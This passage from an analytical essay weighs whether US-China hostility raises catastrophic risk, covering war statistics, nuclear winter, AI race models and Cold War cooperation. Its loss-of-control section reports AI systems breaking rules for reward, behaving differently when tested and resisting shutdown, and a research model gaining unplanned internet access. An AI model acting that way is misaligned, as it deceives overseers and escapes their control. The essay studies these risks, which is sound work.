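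Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, made a much more careful version of this argument in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018). He used the Correlates of War data, a standard list that includes 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, with battle deaths ranging from 1,000 to more than 16 million. Above about 7,000 deaths, the sizes of the wars fit a *power law*: the number of wars falls steadily as deaths rise but never drops off sharply. In Clauset's fit, wars at least ten times as deadly are only about three and a half times as rare, so a war much worse than the Second World War would be unlikely, but not extremely unlikely.

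He then simulated histories in which the chance and the deadliness of war never changed, and compared them with the real one. The decades since 1945 were not unusual by comparison. Clauset calculated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant change. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), he put the figure at nearly 100 years and acknowledged that it was probably so long partly because there were few wars to analyze. A test this weak could miss a real change, so it doesn't show that the danger is the same as it was in 1914.

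Other statisticians did find a change in much the same data. Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård modelled wars of all sizes instead of concentrating on the largest. In *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels* (2020), they identified 1950 as the most likely point at which wars became less deadly.

Bear Braumoeller's *Only the Dead* (2019) is more pessimistic. Braumoeller found no decline in how deadly wars become once they start. The rate at which states used force against each other did not fall until the end of the Cold War, when it dropped sharply. That drop offers some support for the idea that rivalry matters. He thought that countries within the same international order, such as the American-led one, fight each other less, but that competition between rival orders makes conflict more likely. If he is right, a split into American and Chinese camps would probably lead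 to more fighting. But the Soviet Union's collapse changed much besides the level of hostility, and most of the conflicts he counted were small.

Hardly any of the wars in these datasets were between countries with nuclear weapons, so they may be of little use in predicting how the United States and China would behave. Hanania notes that many international relations scholars believe nuclear weapons have made great-power war unthinkable. He also lists other changes that might make such a war less likely, including greater wealth, faster communication between leaders, and satellites that make it harder to hide an army.

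Nuclear weapons have not stopped all fighting between countries that have them. India and Pakistan fought a limited war in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both tested nuclear weapons. Leaders who trust that nobody will use such weapons may take more risks with smaller attacks. Nuclear weapons may therefore have made great-power war much less likely but any war that happens much worse. Averages from the nineteenth century can't show whether the total danger has risen or fallen.

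### What experts and forecasters expect

Survey results vary widely depending on who is asked and what the question is. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, surveyed 357 strategists in late 2024. About 65% agreed that China would try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, and 40% expected another world war in that time. These percentages are shares of those who answered, not probabilities of war. The survey also predates the trade truce and the summits of 2026.

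In an October 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median estimate among superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, was 1%. Both figures cover every nuclear-armed country, so the risk from a US-China war would be smaller.

In *The Next Taiwan Crisis*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Sacks and Stares judged the danger of a US-China confrontation over Taiwan to be greater than at any time since the 1950s, when Washington drew up plans for nuclear strikes on China. They may be right that the risk has grown, but it could still be small. None of these sources estimates how much it would fall if relations improved.

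### How AI could make a crisis more dangerous

AI could make both of Fearon's problems worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes several ways a race for advanced AI might lead to war.

Automated weapons and cyberattacks could move so fast that leaders have only minutes to respond. A government that feared losing its command centres might then let software decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as the "dead hand", so that it could retaliate even if its leaders were dead. The US-China understandings on human control of nuclear launches make this less likely, but a promise about software is hard to check, and weaker nuclear states might not make one.

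AI might also help in a crisis by giving leaders better information and steadier advice. Rendall and colleagues accept this but warn that AI systems can miss things people understand intuitively, and that an enemy could deceive the systems.

**Uncertainty about who is stronger.** AI capabilities are harder to observe than missile silos, which satellites can count. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that outsiders can estimate the size of a data centre but not what its computers are running. Judging a rival's AI would be even harder if companies kept their best models to themselves. One country might also have secretly broken into the other's military networks. Each side could then enter a crisis expecting to win, like the two states that both valued war at $80. Sharing more information might prevent that, though the post acknowledges that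 it might also frighten a government that learned it was behind.

**Fear for nuclear forces.** Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who worry that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence by finding hidden submarines and mobile launchers, or by making missile defences able to stop any missiles that survived a first strike. In Fearon's model, an advantage to striking first leaves fewer deals that both sides would keep. If that advantage is larger than the damage they would expect war to do to them both, no deal holds, because one side will always want to attack. The expected damage is normally enormous because the other side could retaliate, so AI would be most dangerous if it persuaded one government that it could escape retaliation.

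Fearon himself doubts that it could. In a 2025 essay, *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, he argued that countermeasures could defeat such methods and would be hard for even a superintelligent system to overcome. Someone would also have to build and deploy whatever the system invented, such as thousands of submarine detectors, which would take time. Rendall and colleagues reply that leaders who wrongly believed their forces were vulnerable might still fire early.

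**Attacking a rival's AI programme.** A government that thought its rival was about to build superintelligence might attack to prevent it. The LessWrong post treats this as an extreme commitment problem. It argues that a country that developed superintelligence alone would be more likely than not to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, after which nobody could make it keep its promises. Its rivals might let it go ahead if they could be sure it would share the benefits, but they couldn't be.

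*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND, an American research organisation, examines the risk that a country would attack a rival to stop it from developing advanced AI. Rendall and colleagues cite the paper to support their point that it is hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. Leaders who ordered an attack would have to believe that superintelligence was close and would be decisive, that bombs or cyberattacks could stop the rival's programme, and that they could survive the response. Some strategists think that threats of sabotage could keep the peace.

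Rendall and colleagues still take the possibility seriously. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States risked nuclear war over a much smaller change in the military balance than superintelligence could bring. They also suggest that leaders may be calm about superintelligence only because they think of it as science fiction. That calm may not last. Trump now says "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", although using such a slogan is very different from deciding to bomb Chinese data centres.

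The sceptics seem right that a sudden attack on a rival's AI programme is unlikely while both countries can retaliate with nuclear weapons. AI could more plausibly make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's most advanced chips, so a government that thought AI would decide the future balance of power would have another reason not to back down there.

### How bad a war could be

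A war that stayed conventional would be terrible but not a global catastrophe. In the 2023 war game, the United States and its partners typically lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and thousands of lives within weeks. Sacks and Stares cite an estimate that a war over Taiwan could cost the world economy up to $10 trillion. Even a much longer conventional war would be unlikely to kill a large share of the world's people.

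The greater danger is that the war might turn nuclear. China's policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, but leaders losing a war over Taiwan might fear for their own survival and abandon that policy. Escalation could also begin by mistake. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. American forces attacking these missiles to protect their ships might destroy part of China's nuclear force, and Beijing might conclude that an attack on the rest was coming.

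The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2025 Russia had about 4,300 nuclear warheads in its military stockpile, the United States about 3,700 and China at least 600. China's total had been growing by about 100 a year. The Pentagon expects it to pass 1,000 by 2030.

New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. It had capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, the long-range weapons ready for use. Both can now load more stored warheads onto existing missiles. China was never a party to the treaty, but its growing arsenal is one reason some American planners want a larger force, since they now have to deter two major nuclear powers at once. If the United States expands its arsenal, Chinese planners will have another reason to expand theirs.

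The death toll of a nuclear war would depend largely on whether it caused a nuclear winter. Burning cities could send soot too high into the atmosphere for rain to wash it out, and it would block sunlight for years. In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues used a model to estimate that a US-Russia war with about 4,400 warheads could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine, and that an India-Pakistan war with 500 warheads could kill about 2.5 billion. If their model is right, China's arsenal is already large enough for a war with the United States to cause a worldwide famine.

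Other scientists think the soot would do much less damage. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from a regional war and found that most of the soot stayed too low to cause a nuclear winter. Critics replied that the modelled area contained far less to burn than a dense city centre. The dispute is partly about how much fuel a modern city contains, how fiercely it would burn after a nuclear explosion, and how high the smoke would rise.

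In *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a US National Academies panel reviewed the evidence on each step from the choice of targets through fires, smoke and climate to crops and human societies. The panel found major uncertainties at every step and called for better data and comparisons between models. Neither the worst famine estimates nor the reassuring ones are settled, and a careful government would have to plan for both.

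Even in the worst of these estimates, around three billion people survive. Temperatures would fall less in much of the Southern Hemisphere, and Australia and New Zealand could probably still grow enough food for their own people. Xia and colleagues assumed that international food trade would stop and people would adapt only to a limited extent, so a better response could save many more. For reasons like these, most analysts who have studied the question think even a large nuclear war probably wouldn't end humanity. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 1,000.

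But a war could also involve the future weapons that accounted for most of Clare's estimate, and distance offers little protection against some of them. Nuclear smoke would thin out before it reached New Zealand, but an engineered disease might be as deadly there as anywhere else.

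## Whether rivalry speeds up dangerous technology and weakens safety

A technology race could be dangerous even if the rivals never fight. Clare left these peacetime effects out of his model. Game theorists can't measure them, but they have worked out when a race would, in theory, do a lot of damage to safety and when it would do none.

These models mostly cover safety rather than speed. They assume that each side's resources are fixed, so they can't show whether hostility makes governments spend more.

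### The basic race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work starts from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety level s, its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

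Each team values the possible results as follows:

- 1 if it builds a safe AI itself
- 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI
- 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it

Here e stands for *enmity*, which is how much a team loses if a rival succeeds safely instead. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out values above 1, which would describe teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

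Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. The lead is on the same scale as safety, so D = 0.2 means that the second team could draw level by being 0.2 less safe than the leader. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can do one of two things:

- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability s, and the second team values that success at 1 − e, so it expects s(1 − e).
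- It can overtake the leader by choosing a safety level just below s − D. It then wins, and expects almost s − D.

The second team holds back if s(1 − e) is at least s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses

s = min(1, D/e)

and the probability of disaster is 1 − s. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

For example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. The second team holds back because it expects a payoff of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 from doing so and no more than 0.3 from overtaking. If the leader had chosen a safety level of 0.8, the second team would have expected 0.48 from holding back and almost 0.6 from overtaking, so it would have overtaken and the leader would have lost.

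This table shows the probability of disaster for different leads and levels of enmity:

| Lead | e = 0.2 | e = 0.4 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

The model represents hostility between the United States and China as enmity (e). Risk depends only on the ratio of the lead to enmity, so doubling enmity raises the risk as much as halving the lead. A larger lead lowers the risk, which is one reason some American strategists want their country to stay well ahead.

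In the model, the effect of worsening relations depends on how bad they already are. With a lead of 0.2, an increase in enmity from 0.1 to 0.2 leaves the risk at zero, because the leader still chooses complete safety. An increase from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the risk to 50%, but one from 0.8 to 1 raises it only from 75% to 80%. Someone who accepts the model could therefore still doubt that further deterioration would matter much, if they think Washington and Beijing already see losing the race as close to a disaster.

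The model assumes that a team that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. Nobody knows whether that is even roughly true of AI, so the percentages aren't forecasts. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, but in practice some of them, such as training a system to follow instructions reliably, also make the product better.

### Luck, information and the value of winning

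Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams behave most safely when they don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average risk of disaster is 50% if neither team knows either capability and 67% if both teams know both.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager showed that the harm from information depends partly on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. They added luck through a parameter called *decisiveness*. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's has a 55% chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, 73% if it is 5 and 88% if it is 10. As decisiveness increases without limit, the leader becomes certain to win and chooses the same safety level as in the original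 model.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because dropping a precaution improves a state's chances of winning by more. A state that learns its rival is far behind can be more careful, but two states that learn they are nearly level both have a strong reason to drop precautions. In the main simulation, public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness was above about 6.

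Decisiveness is hard to measure for AI. More data and computing power have improved AI fairly steadily for at least a decade, which suggests that the country with more of both would probably win. But if superintelligence requires an idea nobody has had yet, luck will matter more and cutting corners on safety will help less.

Adding luck to the model didn't change the result about enmity. However much the states knew, more enmity either made them less careful or made no difference. But Emery-Xu and colleagues pointed out that enmity comes partly from the technology. A state loses little if a bitter enemy builds a slightly better fighter jet first, but it could lose a great deal if a rival is first to something that changes the balance of power, even when relations are fairly good. Better US-China relations would therefore remove only part of the enmity, and perhaps only a small part if both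 governments came to believe that superintelligence would let its owner dominate everyone else.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered what happens if a losing state's tests can cause a disaster. Each state then controls less of the total risk and gains less from its own caution, so both become less careful. They found that a state also becomes less careful when its rival minds disasters less. They suggest that autocracies may mind less than democracies, as they seem to with casualties in war, but this is an assumption about governments in general, not evidence about how China manages AI.

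A larger lead doesn't always make a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy technologies before they know how to make them safe. In the model, if two states are very hostile and the weaker one is fairly capable, the weaker state will gamble on a risky technology to get ahead. The danger to both falls if it catches up. In the basic version of the model, a state too far behind to win does no harm.

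### When self-interest favours caution

In these models, each side chooses how careful to be, but governments might face a simpler choice between racing and holding back. The RAND report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models that choice for two countries. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks.

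In their model, each country chooses either a normal or an accelerated pace. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both also pay a cost, c, for the added risk of catastrophe. Two countries moving at the same pace have equal chances, but a cautious country facing an accelerating one has a smaller chance, x. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore pays if

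(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose A is 100, B is 60, x is 25% and c is 15. If both countries are cautious, each expects 80, the average of A and B. A country that accelerates alone expects 75% of 100 plus 25% of 60, minus 15, which is 75, so it has no reason to accelerate.

Now suppose relations get worse, and coming second to an enemy is worth only 20. Two cautious countries expect 60 each, but one that accelerates alone expects 65. Both therefore accelerate and end up with 45 each. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. Abraham and colleagues' model has no separate number for hostility, but hostility can push two countries into this position by making second place worse.

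The countries may still race even in the friendlier case, because each will accelerate if it expects the other to. This assumes that the catastrophic risk is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so holding back would only reduce a country's chance of winning. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption matters. If two reckless programmes were much more dangerous than one, a country might do better to stay cautious even while its rival raced.

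In a version of the model with many rounds, cooperation was easier if AGI was unlikely to arrive in the next round, because a country that cheated would face punishment for longer. Restraint might therefore get harder to maintain as AGI gets closer. The threat of punishment also works only if each country can tell when the other has sped up.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) think the race to superintelligence is already a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, which is the usual reason given for racing, then a race could also provoke a war or end with nobody in control of the winning system. Two governments that put survival first would then both prefer to hold back, provided each believed the other would. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*,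 similarly found that risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculated how bad a catastrophe would have to be for self-interest to favour a moratorium. In their model, two states each decide once whether to race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and catastrophe is a loss of C, which can be much larger than 1. The winner's advantage, W, is how much better it is to win safely than to lose safely, and it depends partly on hostility. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

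For two equally capable states, in the case where extra effort most reliably brings victory, racing against a rival that has paused raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. If the value of the prize, W, is 1, this gain is worth 0.32. But if the state wins, it has a 15% chance of losing the prize and also suffering the catastrophe, whose harm is C. Racing stops being worthwhile when 0.82 × 0.15 × (1 + C) is more than 0.32, or when C is above about 1.6 times the value of the prize.

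Pausing while the rival races makes sense only if C is above about 8.9. When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state will pause if it trusts the other to pause, and race otherwise. If less hostility reduced W to 0.7, the two thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

Most leaders would presumably agree that human extinction is more than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, but they may not accept that the risk is 15%. If they thought racing gave the same advantage with only a 1% risk, C would have to be about 38 before they would pause if their rival had paused. They might also expect a catastrophe to be much less severe than extinction.

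If the race is uneven, with one state ahead by 0.2, the leader will readily pause, but the weaker state will join it only if C is above about 3.6. Below that, the weaker state sees the leader's pause as a chance to overtake. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes a very similar danger.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because fear of losing control is growing. They cite opinion polls, open letters from scientists, the AI safety summit that Britain hosted in 2023 and Biden's executive order on AI safety that year. Most of this evidence is about the public, scientists and Western governments. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Two of the authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. That doesn't make the mathematics wrong,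 but we can't use it to work out how large leaders in Washington and Beijing think C is.

### How racing could lead to loss of control

The models assume that less care makes a disaster more likely. Rendall and colleagues explain why this could be true of AI. Developers train an AI system by rewarding its behavior, but they mostly can't tell why it behaves as it does. A system might behave well because it shares its developers' goals, or because behaving well is the best way to get the reward. The difference might appear only once the system is in use.

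Existing AI systems already show signs of the problem. Rendall and colleagues cite cases in which systems knowingly broke rules to get a reward, and others in which they recognised they were being tested and changed their behaviour. A superintelligent system with the wrong goal could be dangerous without hating people. It would have reason to resist control, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and when no one can switch the system off.

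Rendall and colleagues think a race would make this worse mainly by leaving less time to solve the problem and by taking people and money away from safety research. Racing governments would also keep more secrets, so outside experts would have less chance to notice mistakes. And developers would be tempted to loosen the restraints on their systems.

Even responsible developers will sometimes disagree about whether a system is safe, and then the most optimistic one may decide for everybody. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous system is safe. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead. A national regulator could stop that developer within its own country, but no regulator has authority over both American and Chinese developers.

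Fear of the rival could also make leaders knowingly accept more danger. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind. In the basic race model, these officials would have an enmity close to 1.

The strength of this argument depends on how likely AI is to seek power against its developers' wishes, and experts disagree widely about that. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Such a system might still be too weak to do much harm. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential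 risk or that it poses none.

The argument also holds only if extra time would help. If AI is easy to control, developers will manage it even in a race. If it is so hard to control that another ten years wouldn't help, a slower project would only postpone the disaster. Rivalry makes the most difference between these extremes, where a few more years or a few more tests would have been enough. Even a developer with no rivals could lose control of its AI through overconfidence, so ending the race would not remove all of the risk.

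### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

American officials have openly described AI development as a race. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*, and it has cited the risk of falling behind to argue against regulation.

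In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh describes the idea that China is racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who cite the essay, add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit from looser rules. Some people who promote the idea probably believe it, while others may be exaggerating the threat.

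Rendall and colleagues largely agree that China does not yet appear to be racing. At least in public, its government doesn't talk or act as if it were trying to build superintelligence before the United States. Neither country has imposed the kind of secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the United States has raced consistently, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China.

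Some of the evidence points the other way. Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, has set out a path to superintelligence and announced more than $53 billion of investment. CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) says that many decision-makers in both countries see themselves as in a struggle for advantage in AI, and that the competition is already under way. But a company's plans are not a national programme, and a government can compete hard over chips, robots and military software without trying to be the first to build superintelligence.

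China's leaders may also be taking superintelligence more seriously. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

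The essay is better evidence of concern than of racing. A government that expects an intelligence explosion has more reason to fear both losing control and its rival getting there first. In Abraham and colleagues' model, both the shared cost and the advantage of winning would rise, and the essay doesn't show which would rise more.

China would also find it hard to race at the moment. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. The estimate compares only two sites, so the gap between the two countries' total capacity could be smaller or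 larger.

This gap makes Chinese intentions harder to judge, because a government that wanted to race but lacked the chips might look much like one that didn't want to. Rivalry can also slow dangerous technology as well as speed it up, since Washington restricts chip exports partly to hold back Chinese AI. If the gap gives American developers a large lead, they can be more careful under the basic race model. But in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a hostile rival that is behind but still capable may take risks with safety.

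On the public evidence, Ó hÉigeartaigh seems right that Beijing has not committed itself to reaching superintelligence first. But Americans could still race if they falsely believed that it had. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the US Air Force came to believe in 1957 that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and would have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States rushed to build its own. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four, but by 1965 the American total had passed 1,000. Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of an AI race could similarly push China into one.

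### How much of the haste comes from Beijing

The leading American AI companies would probably race each other even if US-China relations were good, because the first to build a much better system could win customers and investors from the others. Abraham and colleagues describe overlapping races among companies, researchers and countries. In 2025, for example, Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI.

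In the basic race model, adding competitors generally makes the race more dangerous because the second-place team tends to be closer to the leader. In one case where teams know each other's capabilities, the average risk rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five. If an American leader's closest competitor is also American, better relations with China may do little to slow the leader.

Suppose an American company leads another American company by 0.1, with enmity of 0.2 between them, and leads a Chinese company by 0.4, with enmity of 1. To keep the other companies from overtaking it, its safety level can be no higher than 0.5 (0.1/0.2) for the American competitor and 0.4 (0.4/1) for the Chinese one. It therefore chooses 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%.

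If better relations reduced enmity with the Chinese company from 1 to 0.8, the leading company could raise its safety level to 0.5, and the risk would fall to 50%. Improving relations further would not lower the risk, because competition with the other American company would now limit the leader's safety level. The numbers are invented, but US-China hostility could make a real race worse in the same way without being its main cause.

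Hostility could still matter a great deal by discouraging regulation. Competing companies may all want to slow down but be unable to unless someone makes them do it together. The US government could require American companies to slow down, but it will be reluctant if it thinks China would then take the lead. Companies that don't want regulation also have an incentive to encourage that fear. In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for measures to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

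Regulation might have been weak anyway, since Trump opposes many kinds of it and AI companies would lobby against new rules whatever China did. Better relations would remove one of their best arguments but might not change the outcome.

The Manhattan Project shows how hard it is to separate a rival's influence from a programme's own momentum. Fear of a German bomb helped start it, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. Emery-Xu and colleagues also link that fear to the risks people on the project were willing to take, including the Trinity test, which the physicist Edward Teller had worried might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues' calculations showed this was very unlikely, but some of them remained worried until after the test.

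Trinity, the first nuclear test, took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. The United States was still at war with Japan, but it was no longer racing Germany for the bomb. A race can create an organisation that keeps hurrying after the rival has dropped out, so improving relations late in an AI race might do less good than preventing the race.

In 2026 OpenAI showed that a leading AI company can pause some training despite competition from China and other American companies. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that rewards a system for good results, according to Axios. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes this second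 pause and new precautions, including training its frontier models without live internet access.

The pauses are evidence against the strongest version of the race argument, that competition prevents any company from stopping. But both were short, and a company can make up two weeks much more easily than six months. The September pause also followed a specific failure inside OpenAI. A company would find it harder to stop for a danger that was only predicted, particularly if competitors didn't believe in it and kept going.

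## Whether hostility prevents cooperation on shared dangers

Some dangers require action by both the US and Chinese governments. OpenAI, for example, could pause its own training in September 2026, but it could not make anyone in China pause too. The last of the claim's three premises is that hostility stops the two governments from acting on such dangers.

The premise combines two statements. Hostility makes cooperation less likely, and the cooperation it prevents would have reduced the risk of catastrophe. The added risk is the product of the two effects:

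added risk = (P(calm) − P(hostile)) × (R(without) − R(with))

Here P is the chance that the two governments cooperate, which depends on their relations, and R is the risk of catastrophe, which depends on whether they cooperate. Suppose an agreement on AI would cut the risk from 2% to 1.5%, and hostility lowers the chance of reaching one from 60% to 20%. Hostility then adds 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2 percentage points, to the risk. It would add nothing if it didn't change the chance of an agreement, or if an agreement didn't change the risk.

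Hostility might not affect cooperation, because enemies may work together against a danger they both fear, and friendly governments may fail to. For example, China concealed the spread of SARS for months in 2002 and 2003, when its relations with the United States were much better than they are now.

The lost cooperation might also have been useless or even harmful. In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown security flaws in software. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the company's programme for repairing such flaws included no Chinese institutions at its launch, though it has since grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model. Chinese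 hospitals and power companies presumably use some of the same software and could have repaired it sooner with access to the programme or the model. But the model can also be used to find flaws to attack, so sharing it might have made both countries less safe.

### Cooperation between enemies before 1972

In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, asked the World Health Organization (WHO) to rid the world of smallpox. The Soviet Union had only recently rejoined the WHO after walking out in 1949. It donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and from 1967 an American doctor, Donald Henderson, ran the campaign. Smallpox was then still killing about two million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

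The campaign to eradicate smallpox did not weaken either country's military, and both the United States and the Soviet Union gained from it, because neither could safely stop vaccinating its own people while travellers might bring the disease back. Progress was also fairly easy to check, since smallpox leaves visible scars. But in the same years the Soviet military was secretly preparing smallpox as a weapon. The campaign saved many millions of lives, but it may also have made a deliberate epidemic more dangerous, because people became more vulnerable to smallpox once routine vaccination ended.

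The Cuban missile crisis led to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. In October 1962 American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line for typed messages, which required no disarmament or verification.

The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the area were going to help the ship. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war.

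In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Scientists had found fallout from such tests in milk and children's teeth, and people in many countries wanted the tests to stop. Each government could also catch the others cheating without entering their territory, because an explosion in the open air spreads radioactive debris.

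Underground tests were hard to tell apart from earthquakes. Washington wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, but Moscow suspected spying and would allow no more than three, so the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty. The treaty reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race, and the United States carried out more nuclear tests after it than before.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 probably reduced the risk of nuclear war. President John F. Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, though the treaty is only one of the reasons. American and Soviet diplomats negotiated it while the Soviet Union was arming North Vietnam against American troops. They could agree because both governments feared new nuclear powers, and the Soviets particularly feared a nuclear-armed West Germany. The superpowers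 also had to give up little. They kept their nuclear weapons and promised to negotiate in good faith about disarmament, while other countries gave up the right to build such weapons and accepted inspections.

These agreements suggest that even extremely hostile governments can cooperate when they fear the same thing and cooperation requires little sacrifice. The Cuban missile crisis, the worst crisis of the Cold War, made cooperation more likely because it frightened both governments.

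But a list of agreements leaves out the ones that hostility prevented. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear activities. The plan failed because Soviet leaders didn't trust the United States to give up its own bombs once the system was running. In May 1960 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane two weeks before a Paris summit where the leaders had planned to discuss a test ban, and the summit collapsed. The Soviet Union tested the largest bomb ever exploded the following year, and the partial ban wasn't signed until 1963.

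Hostility also delayed US-Soviet talks on limiting nuclear missiles. President Johnson was about to announce the talks in August 1968 when Soviet tanks entered Czechoslovakia. He called off the announcement, and the talks began 15 months later under Nixon. Meanwhile, both countries kept building missiles and developing ways to put several warheads on each one.

China took part in almost none of this. Taiwan's government held China's seat at the WHO until 1972, and the People's Republic eliminated smallpox within its borders on its own. Beijing denounced the test ban as a fraud, tested its first bomb in 1964 and did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. So the early Cold War is weaker evidence about US-China cooperation than about US-Soviet cooperation.

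Washington and Beijing could communicate in a crisis even before they had diplomatic relations. Their ambassadors met in Warsaw, and in June 1962, when Beijing feared an invasion from Taiwan, the American ambassador told his Chinese counterpart that the United States would not support one. This assurance required little of Washington and gave Beijing a reason not to prepare for war with the United States.

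### What hostility has cost the United States and China

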